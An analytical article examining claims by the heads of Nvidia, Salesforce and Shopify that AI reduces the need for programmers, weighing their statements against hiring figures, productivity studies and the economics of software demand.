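# Jensen Huang, Marc Benioff and Tobi Lütke on No Longer Needing Programmers

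## Three different claims about programmers

Between February 2024 and April 2025, the heads of three technology companies made widely quoted statements about artificial intelligence (AI) and the need for programmers. In February 2024, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told an audience in Dubai that children no longer need to learn to program. In December 2024, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, said his company would add no software engineers in 2025. In late March 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of Shopify, whose software runs online shops, sent his staff a memo telling teams to show that AI could not do a job before asking for more people. He made the memo public in April.

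The three claims are about different things, though together they can sound like a single forecast that companies will soon do without programmers. Huang gave advice on what children should study, Benioff described one company's hiring plan for one year, and Lütke set a rule for approving requests for staff. None of them said that a company should dismiss the engineers it already had. Martin (2024), in *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff*, quotes Benioff as expecting Salesforce to "probably be larger" in five years.

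Much of the disagreement depends on what a few terms mean. Programming, or coding, means writing instructions for a computer in a formal language such as Python. A software engineer does that and also decides what the software should do, designs it, tests it and keeps it running. In Platformer's 2026 interview *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer*, Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code at the AI company Anthropic, estimated that typing code used to fill maybe half of his day, and that talking to users, planning and debugging filled the rest. So AI could take over all the programming and companies might still want software engineers. Headcount is the number of people a team or company employs. It can stay flat in a year of busy hiring if as many people leave as join.

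### What would show each claim right or wrong

A child who was ten when Huang spoke will look for a first job between 2032 and 2036. Huang's advice will have been right if, by then, people who never learned a programming language earn as much and get as much out of computers as similar people who did. One reason it might turn out wrong is that someone may still have to understand code to check what the AI wrote. Falling enrolment in computer science wouldn't show whether he was right, since it might only mean that families had followed his advice. Today's job market for graduates is better evidence, but it is still indirect, because those graduates chose their courses years ago and the tools keep changing.

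Huang's argument also has a gap. By NVIDIA's own account of the talk, he said that the industry's job was to create computing technologies "that nobody has to program". That is a goal, so the advice to children follows only if the industry reaches it before they start work, and only if a skill that nobody needs also does nobody much good.

Benioff's claim is the easiest to check because it only requires counting engineers, but the result depends on whether one counts gross hiring (everyone who joined) or net hiring (joiners minus leavers). If 80 of a company's 1,000 engineers leave in a year and it hires 80 replacements, its gross hiring is 80 and its net hiring is zero. The company has then broken a promise of "no new engineers" but kept a promise of "no more engineers". The reason Benioff gave was that AI had raised his engineers' productivity by more than 30%. Headcount figures can't confirm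 this, because a company that had overhired or wanted higher profits would also stop hiring.

A rule like Lütke's is neither true nor false, but it rests on a belief that AI can now do enough of the work for the question to be worth asking every time. The rule is good if the teams that went without extra people still got their work done, and bad if they fell behind. If Shopify approved every request regardless, the rule made no difference. Judging it would require a record of requests, refusals and what happened afterwards. Lütke's memo to Shopify staff covers "Headcount and resources" for all teams and does not single out programmers. Forrester's *What You Can Learn From Shopify's CEO's Memo On Workforce AI* objects that "You can't prove a negative". This is fair up to a point, since a team can show that it tried AI and failed, but can hardly show that no way of using AI would have worked.

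Benioff conflated two of the claims. According to Cloud Wars, he said that it "may not be the right thing to learn how to code anymore", citing Salesforce's plan to hire no engineers that year. One company's hiring plan for a single year is weak evidence about careers that will begin in the 2030s.

### From finishing a line to finishing a week's work

All three claims depend on how much of a programmer's work AI can do, which changed a great deal between the first statement and the last. When Huang spoke, the usual coding tool was an add-on to the programmer's text editor. Cherny said that even when he joined Anthropic in September 2024, the best such tools could do was "fancy autocomplete." The programmer began a line and the tool completed it.

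A coding agent, by contrast, takes a request in ordinary language, writes code, runs it and corrects the errors, repeating this over many steps. In Platformer's *Replit's CEO on building a company that can run itself*, Amjad Masad, chief executive of the software company Replit, dates his company's agent to September 2024 and says that rivals copied it. Anthropic released Claude Code in 2025. By the time of Lütke's memo, Shopify's developers already had Claude Code, along with the coding tools Copilot and Cursor. Huang spoke before such agents existed, Benioff a few months after they appeared, and Lütke when his company was already using them.

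The best-known measure of progress since then comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The second figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now finish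 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The week is how long the work would take someone with little or no knowledge of the project, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An engineer who has worked on the same software for years would be faster. The models do best where a computer can check the answer. For the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, a task that calls for judgment. Its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

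### How many engineers a company needs

Suppose that AI does make engineers more productive. What happens to their number depends on a second quantity, which executives mention far less often:

engineers needed = work wanted ÷ output per engineer

Suppose a company has 100 engineers and AI raises each engineer's output by 30%.

| Growth in the work wanted | Calculation | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
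| None | 100 ÷ 1.3 | about 77 |
| 30% | 130 ÷ 1.3 | 100 |
| 50% | 150 ÷ 1.3 | about 115 |

A company needs fewer engineers if the work it wants done grows more slowly than their productivity, and more if it grows faster. Benioff's two statements, a productivity gain of over 30% and no added engineers, are consistent if Salesforce wanted about 30% more engineering work. If it had wanted the same amount as before, it would have had more engineers than it needed.

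Work might well grow, because more people want software when it is cheaper. Economists call this a Jevons effect if demand rises so much that total spending on producing the cheaper thing goes up. The name comes from William Stanley Jevons, who described the effect for coal in 1865. The bottom row of the table is such a case. Cherny expects that many companies will need fewer engineers to do the same work, and that many others will need more because they can now start more products.

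Output per engineer is the weak point in the formula, because nobody knows how to measure it well. Replit reported that the amount of code each of its engineers shipped nearly tripled in six months. If output per engineer tripled and the amount of work stayed constant, about 33 engineers could replace 100. Yet Masad expects Replit to employ more people in three years than it does now, and he concedes that "volume of code is not always better". The explanation is probably partly that Replit wants far more software than it used to, and partly that lines of code are a poor measure of useful work.

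Faster coding also raises total output by less than the gain in coding speed. If coding takes half of an engineer's time, as Cherny estimates, and AI doubles coding speed, a ten-hour job takes seven and a half hours, so output rises by a third. Even if coding took no time, the job would still take five hours, so output could at most double until AI took on the other half of the work as well.

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is a real example with the same 30% figure. Its finance chief, Susan Li, said in January 2026 that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, as Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026) reports. Meta's total headcount grew 6% over the same year, according to Briefly's *Meta boss says AI is letting one employee do the work*. If the number of engineers grew at the same rate, Meta was getting about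 38% more engineering work done than a year earlier (1.3 × 1.06).

*Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes planning exercises in which Meta's executives explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%. For the remaining 40% to do the same work, each person would have to produce two and a half times as much, far more than 1.3 times. Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026 and called off its planning for a further round in November. By then staff were in revolt, and internal data suggested that the agents were not delivering the gains Meta had hoped for.

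The formula also wrongly assumes that a company can hire engineers in any quantity. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, points out that someone has to answer the alarm when software fails at night, and puts the minimum for a healthy on-call rota at six engineers. Meta had in mind smaller teams, of three to five.

### What each speaker had to sell

Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on. If people stop writing code and start telling AI models what they want, more of the world's computing will run on those chips. In the same Dubai talk, Huang urged governments to build their own AI infrastructure. That month Nvidia reported record yearly data center revenue of $47.5 billion, according to The FPS Review's *Computer Science Courses No Longer Necessary Thanks to AI, NVIDIA CEO Says*.

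Salesforce sells Agentforce, a product that lets companies build AI agents for customer service, sales and other office work. Benioff credited Agentforce and other AI tools for the productivity gain behind his hiring plan. He announced a new version that same December and planned to hire 2,000 people to sell it, according to *Salesforce's Marc Benioff bashes Microsoft* (Brady, 2024). He calls Salesforce "customer zero" for its own products (Fortune, 2025). The hiring freeze was therefore also a product demonstration, so the 30% figure deserves the same caution as any other figure in a sales pitch.

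Shopify is mostly a buyer of AI. It offers AI features to shopkeepers, but The Stack notes that these combine Shopify's own data with leading language models. Lütke gains if sales grow faster than the payroll and loses if the agents can't do the work. He also wrote the memo for his own employees, and said he posted it on X because it was already leaking. His rule is therefore somewhat better evidence of what a customer for AI believes, but it doesn't show that the belief is correct.

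### Other chief executives

Masad, who spent some 15 years making coding easier to learn, has gone further than Huang and now advises, "You don't need to code anymore". He expects layoffs along the way but more jobs overall, spread across more and smaller companies. He too sells a coding agent. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, predicted in a January 2025 interview that Meta and others would probably have, within the year, an AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", as Fortune (2025) quoted him. He added that it would "augment" the people working on the code, according to Speak AI's *#2255*, a machine transcript of the interview. In 2026 he told his staff that agents had not progressed as quickly as he had expected, according to a Reuters report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta Laid Off Staff in Favour of Agentic Coding*.

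The journalist Casey Newton, who interviewed technology executives about AI and jobs in 2026, had expected more of them to predict job losses. He writes in Platformer's *This founder isn't hiring junior engineers anymore* that most told him AI would only increase demand for software engineers and other knowledge workers. The first guest to disagree outright was the founder in the title, Eugenia Kuyda of the app-building company Wabi, who called hiring junior people "completely unsustainable for a startup". Newton interviewed only a handful of people, most of whom sell software or AI, and they did not always use "engineer" in its usual sense. Cherny predicted 100 times more engineers than today, but he was counting everyone who uses an agent to write code. Huang had used "programmer" in much the same way in Dubai, when he said that everybody in the world was now one.

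## Huang: should children learn to program?

### What he said in Dubai

Huang made his remark on the first day of the World Governments Summit in February 2024. Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for artificial intelligence, was interviewing him (World Governments Summit, *Omar Al Olama interviews founder of NVIDIA*). About 18 minutes in, Al Olama asked what people should learn and how they should educate their children. Huang recalled that for 10 or 15 years almost everybody on such a stage had called it vital for children to learn computer science and for everyone to learn to program. "And in fact, it's almost exactly the opposite," he said. He said the industry's job was to make technology "such that nobody has to program". The company Fireflies transcribed the interview by machine (*Full Interview*), and a contributor to the discussion site Slashdot posted a transcription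 from the video (theodp, *Nvidia CEO Says Kids Shouldn't Learn To Code*). The two versions of his answer agree almost word for word.

He didn't say whether the opposite was that not everybody has to learn or that nobody should. Many reports, like theodp's title, chose the second reading, but nothing in the transcripts supports it, and Huang never told parents to keep their children away from programming.

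Reports also said that Huang recommended other subjects. Thubron, in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's message to kids*, lists biology, education, manufacturing and farming as the "more important skills" that Huang wanted people to focus on. In the transcripts, Huang gives those four as examples of fields whose experts can now put computers to work without writing code. He recommended a subject only when Al Olama asked what to study at university. He chose human biology, which he expects to become a branch of engineering. He also called it vital to "upskill everyone" in using AI, so he still wanted people to learn about computers.

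### The argument in steps

The argument that most reports took from the talk runs as follows:

1. Computers now take instructions in human language.
2. So anyone can direct a computer.
3. So a formal programming language is no longer worth teaching to everyone.
4. So children should learn a subject such as biology instead.

The claim about human language was premature in early 2024. Thubron cites a 2023 Purdue University study in which ChatGPT got more than half of a set of programming questions wrong. The claim has held up well since then, because coding agents now finish tasks that would take a newcomer to the project a week.

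Anyone can ask a computer for something, but fewer people can say exactly what they want, or notice that they got something else. Andrew Ng, who teaches AI and writes a newsletter about it, gives an example in Ng (2025), *Learn the Language of Software*. He needed background images for a course, and a collaborator who had studied art history asked the image generator Midjourney for particular historical styles, palettes and artists. The collaborator got the result he wanted. Ng didn't know those terms, and his own attempts were worse. He thinks that people who know some code have the same advantage when they ask an AI for software.

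Someone also has to check the result. Sina's *AI摧毁岗位是胡扯！* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a later Huang interview, argues that reviewers need to understand code better as agents write more of it. A change to 40 files can pass every test and still be unsafe to merge. This is a good reason for some people to learn programming thoroughly, but not for teaching it to every child.

The case for teaching everyone to program has to be that it teaches something besides a programming language. Beginners learn to break a problem into parts, think of every case and find out why something failed. They also find out quickly that they have made a mistake, because a program with a mistake in it usually doesn't work. A child who only asks an agent for programs may miss much of this practice, since the agent finds and corrects the errors. Slashdot's readers debated this in February 2024. One said that coding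 teaches people to turn an idea into a procedure, and another replied that algebra should do that first. A third called coding "a shop class, not a core class", useful to try but not necessary for all. None of them offered evidence that the habits carry over to other kinds of thinking. Huang's argument doesn't cover these habits, because it is only about whether people will need to know a programming language.

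The last step is the weakest. Schools teach many subjects, so a child can learn both biology and some programming. Huang also assumes that knowledge of biology or farming will keep its value longer than knowledge of programming, but another Slashdot reader expected AI to become very good at those fields too. Huang could answer that it still takes an expert to decide which problems are worth solving. But software engineers are needed for the same reason, as he himself argued two years later.

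### The critics, and Huang's clarification

John Carmack, the programmer who co-created the video game Doom, posted a reply on 26 February 2024, which TechSpot reproduces in part. Coding "was never the source of value", he wrote, and "Problem solving is the core skill." Carmack agreed that traditional programming would stop being a barrier to entry, but added that the discipline and precision it demands would stay useful elsewhere.

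Jungpil Hahn, a professor at the National University of Singapore, took Huang to mean that learning programming, "or more broadly, computer science", may no longer be necessary, and objected in *You Think AI Will Render Coding Redundant?* (Hahn, 2024). Huang had mentioned computer science in Dubai, so the reading is fair, but his argument is only about writing code. It gives no reason to stop studying how computers work or what they can compute.

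Other sceptics pointed to history. Thubron mentions experts who recalled earlier technologies that were expected to make a field obsolete but came to be used alongside the older methods. Ng cites the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon, who in the 1960s thought the programming occupation far more likely to "become extinct" than to become all-powerful. Programmers were then moving from punched cards to keyboards, and Ng says this made it a better time to start programming. Later tools made programming easier again, and he concludes that more people should learn it as it gets easier.

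That record is a reason to distrust confident forecasts, but coding agents differ from earlier tools. Until recently, every new tool still needed a person who could write exact instructions in a formal language. A coding agent fills in what the instructions leave out, work that used to require a programmer.

Ng predicts that people will look back on advice not to learn programming as "some of the worst career advice ever given". He doesn't name Huang. The same letter advertises a course on building apps with coding agents, so he has something to sell. He recommends learning only enough coding to use the AI tools well. One could test whether this helps by giving the same agent to people with and without some knowledge of programming and comparing what they build.

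Huang clarified his position in March 2024 at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference. According to TechSpot, he said people "ought to learn all kinds of skills" and compared programming to juggling, playing the piano and calculus. Programming would not be "essential for you to be a successful person", he said, but anyone who wanted to learn it should, "because we're hiring programmers". This is compatible with everything in Carmack's post. Ng still disagrees, because he thinks some coding would help people in many professions, while Huang said they need only be able to prompt an AI and asked, "who can't be a prompt engineer?" Huang's comparison with calculus also leaves open whether schools should teach programming, since they teach calculus to many pupils who will never need it.

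### The task and the job

Huang spent much of 2026 arguing that AI would not put software engineers out of work. He didn't deny that AI could write the code. "Coding as it turns out is just typing," he said at that year's Cisco AI Summit, as quoted in Chiang's *Coding Is Just Typing, Then What?*. He meant that typing is a task and not the job. In May he told an audience that "the purpose of a software engineer is not the code" but to solve problems and invent things, according to the Milken Institute's *Leading in the Age of AI* (2026). Carmack had written nearly the same thing in reply to him.

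His favourite example is radiology. AI researchers once predicted that radiologists would be the first to lose their jobs, because computers would read scans better than people. Huang says computers did surpass people at this around 2020, yet the number of radiologists grew because hospitals could study more scans and treat more patients, so they wanted more radiologists. Fortune (2026) adds that reading images was only part of the job. Radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and sometimes carry out procedures.

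Like radiologists, software engineers have other work to do. But hospitals generally need a qualified doctor to take responsibility for a diagnosis, however good the machine is, whereas most software can be released without approval from anyone with a licence.

Huang says that his own staff fit the pattern. In April 2026 he said that engineers who know how to work with AI are busier than ever (Fortune, 2026). In July he said that his engineers now preferred building agents to writing Python, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says his engineers would rather build agents than write code*. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he predicted that Nvidia would employ more software engineers. But Nvidia has been growing very fast, so it might need more engineers whatever AI did to their productivity.

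Huang called two different claims "complete nonsense". At the Computex trade show in Taipei, around the start of June 2026, he said it about talk of AI reducing jobs. In a July interview with Mike Allen of Axios, as quoted by Sina, he said it about the claim that AI will destroy half of all jobs. The second denial is much easier to defend. In the same interview he said that some jobs would be automated, and that "If your job is the task", it would probably disappear or change.

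### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In September 2026, Huang said the forecast that AI would write 90% of code had proved wrong. The best-known forecast of this kind came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. A month after Huang's remark, Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September.

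The two statements can both be true. The filing covers only Anthropic, which makes a leading coding agent and has a strong incentive to use it, and it describes a month about a year after Amodei's deadline. It can't show what share of the world's code AI writes, but it does show that 90% is possible at a large software company. Anthropic may not be unusual among AI developers. In a talk transcribed by CEOInterviews, a speaker who is apparently Ng says many of the most advanced teams are approaching 100%.

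Huang's argument holds even if the forecast is right. If writing code is only one task within a programmer's job, AI can do nearly all of it without eliminating the job. Anthropic is a better example of this than Nvidia, because it still has engineers even though Claude writes nearly all the code.

### Are the 2024 and 2026 positions consistent?

Huang's statements are mostly consistent. Most people may never need a programming language even if companies want more software engineers, just as most people never learn to read an X-ray even though hospitals are short of radiologists. Huang had already said in March 2024 that Nvidia was hiring programmers.

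He also uses the words "programmer" and "coder" broadly. He told Fridman that coding now means writing a specification that tells a computer what to build. By that definition, he said, the number of people who can code had gone from 30 million to probably a billion. This would include a carpenter who asks an agent for a program that prices kitchens but still earns a living from carpentry. The increase is therefore not evidence about jobs for engineers.

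Huang may have softened his view on the value of learning to program. When Fridman said there was still value in learning programming languages and the principles of good design, Huang answered, "That's right." He then talked about how precise a specification should be, so it isn't clear how much he meant to concede.

The real conflict is over what to tell young people. Fortune (2026) quotes Huang as saying in the spring of 2026 that it would be "hurtful" to convince graduates not to become software engineers if the United States turned out to need more of them. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that he told the podcaster Ezra Klein in September that predictions of AI doom could scare young people away from college. His Dubai remark is open to the same complaint. A teenager who heard that the head of Nvidia thought programming unnecessary could easily have decided against computer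 science, whatever Huang meant by "the opposite". Ng had called such statements "harmful" more than a year before Huang began making a similar point.

### Will cheaper code mean more engineers?

At Computex, Huang argued that demand for developers would rise because they were producing more. Business Today's *Complete Nonsense…* (2026) reports that he cited a near tripling in the number of commits, or saved changes, on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. He concluded that developers who earn $3 trillion in salaries now produce $9 trillion worth of work, and that companies would want to hire more of them. According to CEOInterviews' *Jensen Huang on AI employment*, he conceded that companies would hire fewer if output had stayed flat.

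There are two problems with this. Commits measure activity, and three times as many saved changes are not necessarily worth three times as much, especially if agents make many small ones. Even if they were, companies would need exactly as many engineers as before, because the amount of work and each engineer's output would both have tripled.

The number of engineers would rise only if there were a Jevons effect. Suppose that AI triples each engineer's output, pay stays the same and the price of software falls to a third. The number of engineers needed then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to the lower price. With an elasticity of 1, demand triples and total spending stays the same. With an elasticity of *e*, a company or industry that had 100 engineers now needs 100 × 3^(*e* − 1).

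| Elasticity | Software wanted, compared with before | Engineers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | about 58 |
| 1 | 3 times | 100 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times | about 173 |

Only the bottom row shows a Jevons effect. Huang is in effect betting that the elasticity is above 1. He thinks companies have long lists of things they would build if they could, which is plausible, but he gave no estimate.

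The table also omits the cost of the AI. Part of the money that used to pay engineers now pays for computing, so spending on software could rise while spending on engineers falls, and Nvidia would gain in either case.

The employment figures so far don't settle the matter. Huang said in May 2026 that the number of software engineering jobs was rising, and pointed to hiring by AI companies. IBTimes UK's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Job-Loss Fears 'Complete Nonsense'* contrasts this with the loss of 107,000 technology jobs in 2026. But that figure may include salespeople and recruiters as well as programmers, and it leaves out everyone who was hired.

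Employment among young workers may matter more here than total employment. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% lower than that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers on a large scale. The comparison includes occupations other than software engineering, and it doesn't prove that AI caused the gap, since hiring in exposed industries can fall for other reasons.

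Still, the pattern fits Huang's own exception for people whose job is the task. Senior engineers decide what to build and are responsible for the result. Beginners more often get a small, well-defined piece of code to write, which is what agents do best. Huang expected the shortage of junior posts to end in about two years. That could happen if companies are still working out how to employ beginners alongside agents, but the shortage could last much longer if agents have taken over the work that beginners used to learn from.

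## Benioff: no new engineers at Salesforce

### What he said, and when

Benioff announced the plan in December 2024 on 20VC, a podcast hosted by the venture capitalist Harry Stebbings. "We're not adding any more software engineers next year," he said, as Martin quotes him. In the same answer he predicted that Salesforce would have fewer customer support engineers and another 1,000 to 2,000 salespeople to explain to customers what AI could do for them.

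A month later he sounded less sure, saying on The Logan Bartlett Show that Salesforce was "seriously debating" the question and that "maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year" (ITPro, *‘Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year’*). On the February 2025 earnings call he was definite again, saying Salesforce would hire no new engineers that year. In July, Fortune (2025) reported that engineering hiring was largely on pause.

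In January 2026, Benioff told the technology talk show TBPN that he had held engineering headcount "mostly flat" at about 15,000, according to ITPro's *‘They’re more productive than ever’*. TelecomTalk reports that he said on the All-In podcast in May that Salesforce had stopped hiring engineers in 2025, and that AI could not yet replace the ones it had. Twelve days after the episode came out, he told investors that engineering headcount had stayed at around 15,000 for about two years. "We're not hiring more engineers," he said, according to Burleigh's *As AI slashes white-collar jobs* (2026).

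Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) is poor evidence of a plan for 2027. It reported in June 2026 that the company would add no engineers in the coming year because AI had raised productivity by more than 30%. Benioff said this almost word for word on 20VC in December 2024, so someone most likely mistook an old quotation for a new one.

### Hiring nobody is not the same as staying flat

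Benioff sometimes claims zero gross hiring of engineers and sometimes only zero net hiring. The difference depends on attrition, the share of staff who leave in a year for reasons other than layoffs. Attrition among Salesforce's engineers is assumed here to be 8%.

| | No hiring for a year | Flat headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the start | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Leavers | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Joiners | 0 | 1,200 |
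| Engineers at the end | 13,800 | 15,000 |
| Output after a 30% gain, in engineers at the old productivity | 17,940 | 19,500 |

With a flat headcount, a 30% gain is like having 4,500 more engineers. Without any hiring, it is like having 2,940 more, so Salesforce could have lost 1,200 people and still got about 20% more work done. Both policies are consistent with Benioff's explanation, but only a flat headcount would create openings for job seekers, at 1,200 a year.

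If the number of engineers stayed at 15,000 for two years, about 2,400 must have joined at this rate of attrition. The exact figure depends on the assumed rate, but some engineers will have left in that time, and others must have replaced them.

Some of the replacements may not have been outside hires. Internal candidates filled 38% of open positions in fiscal year 2026 (February 2025 to January 2026), up from 31% the year before, according to Salesforce's *FY26 Stakeholder Impact Report*. A support worker who retrains as an engineer adds to the engineering headcount without being what most people would call a new hire. Salesforce also gained engineers when it bought Informatica, a data-management company, in the last quarter of fiscal 2026.

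Benioff's wording on 20VC best fits flat headcount, because "not adding" engineers refers to the total number. Headline writers turned it into a ban on hiring, and Benioff did the same two months later.

### What Salesforce's own figures can confirm

The 15,000 figure comes from Benioff. In its annual report, Salesforce (2026) lists 83,334 employees at the end of January 2026, up from 76,453 a year earlier and 72,682 the year before that, but its section on staff does not count engineers separately. The total workforce therefore grew by 9% in the year of the supposed freeze, though part of the increase presumably came from the Informatica acquisition.

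It is also unclear who counts as an engineer. The impact report divides employees into "tech" and "non-tech" and says women make up 27.5% of the first group, 41.1% of the second and 35.2% of all employees. These percentages imply that roughly four in ten employees are in tech, though the figures for men give a slightly lower share. Both estimates put the tech workforce at about 30,000 people or more, at least twice Benioff's number. Salesforce also employs "forward deployed engineers", who work inside customers' teams and build AI agents for them. The annual report describes them under professional services. If Benioff's 15,000 covers only the people who build Salesforce's products, the company could add many jobs of this kind while his number stayed flat.

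Job listings suggest that recruitment never stopped completely. Some time after the 20VC interview, Salesforce Ben, a news site for people who work with Salesforce's products, found 48 AI positions advertised in the software engineering team. In another search, it found nearly 300 positions matching "software engineer", compared with over 800 for "account executive", the company's name for a salesperson who handles customers' accounts. The listings don't show how many engineers Salesforce hired, and a keyword search picks up some jobs that only mention engineers, but the company would have had little reason to advertise engineering jobs if it wasn't filling any.

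In April 2026, Benioff announced that Salesforce would take on 1,000 graduates and interns. Salesforce lists engineering among the areas they will work in. A month later, he told investors that the company was not hiring more engineers. Both can be true if the graduates replace people who leave, or if few of them go into engineering.

Critics were suspicious of the graduate programme because Salesforce had laid off about 1,000 people a few months before. Some called it "fire-and-rehire", accusing Salesforce of replacing experienced staff with cheap beginners, according to Entrepreneur's *Marc Benioff of Salesforce Says ‘We’re Hiring 1,000 New Grads’*. Judging that claim would require knowing which jobs Salesforce cut and which jobs the graduates got.

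Salesforce probably kept its engineering headcount about level and continued to replace at least some of the people who left. The claim that it hired no engineers at all is doubtful.

### Where the 30% comes from

Benioff gave the 30% figure on 20VC without saying what Salesforce had measured. It could be lines of code, finished projects, hours saved or the engineers' own impressions, and these measures can produce very different results.

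The figure has also hardly changed. Benioff said "more than 30%" in December 2024, when coding agents were a few months old. In May 2026, TelecomTalk reported that Salesforce was still claiming 30%, though by then Benioff was telling investors that the new agents had brought "even more dramatic capabilities". If Salesforce had measured the gain regularly, it would be surprising to get the same number from such different tools.

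TelecomTalk applies the May figure to the whole company, which is easier to check. Revenue was $37.9 billion in fiscal year 2025 and $41.5 billion in 2026, so revenue per employee rose from about $496,000 to $498,000, less than 1%. Informatica distorts this comparison because the year-end headcount includes its staff, but revenue includes only a few months of its sales. Even if all 6,881 extra employees had come from Informatica, leaving them out would put the rise under 10%. These figures make a 30% gain across the company hard to believe, but they don't refute one among engineers, because revenue per employee also depends on prices and demand.

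Controlled studies are a better guide to what was plausible in 2024. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues studied nearly 5,000 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and gave GitHub Copilot to a randomly chosen group of them. Those with Copilot completed about 26% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. Copilot was then an autocomplete tool of the kind Salesforce's engineers would have had for most of 2024. So "more than 30%" is high but not absurd if Salesforce was counting something like pull requests, though these, like commits, measure activity.

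METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, got a very different result in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well and decided at random, for each of 246 tasks, whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

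The slowdown no longer applies, because the tools have improved so much. In a follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, equivalent to about 22% more output in the same hours. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less time. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no gain. METR thought the true effect was probably larger, because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The agents available in late 2026 are also better than those used in the follow-up.

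The developers in the first trial badly misjudged their own speed, and that finding still matters. If Salesforce got its 30% by asking engineers how much faster they felt, the figure is very weak evidence of a productivity gain.

### Thirteen days instead of 231

Salesforce has given one concrete example. A product team had to move 33 API endpoints, the points at which other programs connect to its software, to a new cloud architecture. The team had estimated that this would take 231 days. With Anthropic's Claude Code it took 13, about 18 times faster than estimated, and Salesforce says there were fewer incidents than with the traditional method. According to Tech Times, engineers defined the task, wrote rules and built reference versions for the agent to follow. The agent then built each piece, testing it and fixing failures repeatedly, and the engineers reviewed the results.

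This job is close to ideal for an agent because it has dozens of similar pieces, a known target and tests that show whether each piece works. The 231 days is an estimate of how long the old way would have taken, and nobody did the job that way to compare. Salesforce also chose which project to publicise, and companies seldom publicise the ones that went badly.

But an 18-fold gain on one project is compatible with a 30% gain overall. If about a quarter of Salesforce's engineering were like this migration, and agents did that work 18 times faster without affecting the rest, total output would rise by about 31%, which would support Benioff's figure. A quarter seems high, even though old software needs a lot of migrating.

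### What the AI costs

In May 2026 Benioff said that Salesforce would "probably use $300 million of Anthropic this year" (Quartz, 2026). The Next Web's *Salesforce expects to spend $300 million on Anthropic tokens this year* (2026) reports that almost all of it would go on coding. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge for their models. Divided among 15,000 engineers, $300 million is $20,000 each.

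Suppose that an engineer costs Salesforce $250,000 a year in pay and overheads. The $300 million would then pay for 1,200 engineers, or 8% of its engineering staff. AI would have to raise output by only 8% to be worth the money, and a 30% gain would be worth over a billion dollars a year. Even someone who doubts the 30% figure can therefore understand why Salesforce would spend on AI instead of more engineers. This estimate leaves out the cost of other AI tools and of any mistakes that reviewers miss.

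### Would Salesforce have stopped hiring anyway?

Overhiring is a more mundane explanation for the freeze. Salesforce grew quickly during the pandemic, and in January 2023 it laid off about 7,000 people, a tenth of its staff. "We hired too many people leading into this economic downturn," Benioff wrote to employees, and he took responsibility. The company laid off another 700 in January 2024. A company in that position would want to keep engineering headcount down even without AI.

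The timing supports this. If the number of engineers had been flat for about two years by May 2026, it stopped growing around spring 2024. Salesforce launched Agentforce that autumn, and coding agents were only just appearing then. AI may well be why the freeze lasted, but it is a poor explanation for why it began. However, "about two years" is imprecise, and the engineers already had simpler coding tools.

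One reply is that Salesforce was not short of money and was hiring heavily elsewhere. MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) records its head of sales saying in December 2025 that selling capacity had risen 23% that year, so the company was not cutting costs everywhere. But a company can spend more on sales and still want to spend less on engineering, especially if investors are pressing for profits. Salesforce returned $14.3 billion to its shareholders in fiscal year 2026. In the quarter to October 2026, its operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs, rose to 22.8% from 21.3% a year before, according to Xinhua's *Salesforce reports record Q3 revenue despite falling net income* (2026). One would expect higher margins if the AI works, but also if the company is simply cutting costs.

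The other common objection is that the freeze was an advertisement for Agentforce. Benioff certainly used it as one, and he was also addressing investors who feared that AI would make Salesforce's software unnecessary. He was still answering them in August 2026, when he said, "We're told agents accessing our system would kill apps", and replied that usage was "exploding" (Millward (2026), in *Salesforce CEO Benioff Says ‘Apps Are Not Dying’*).

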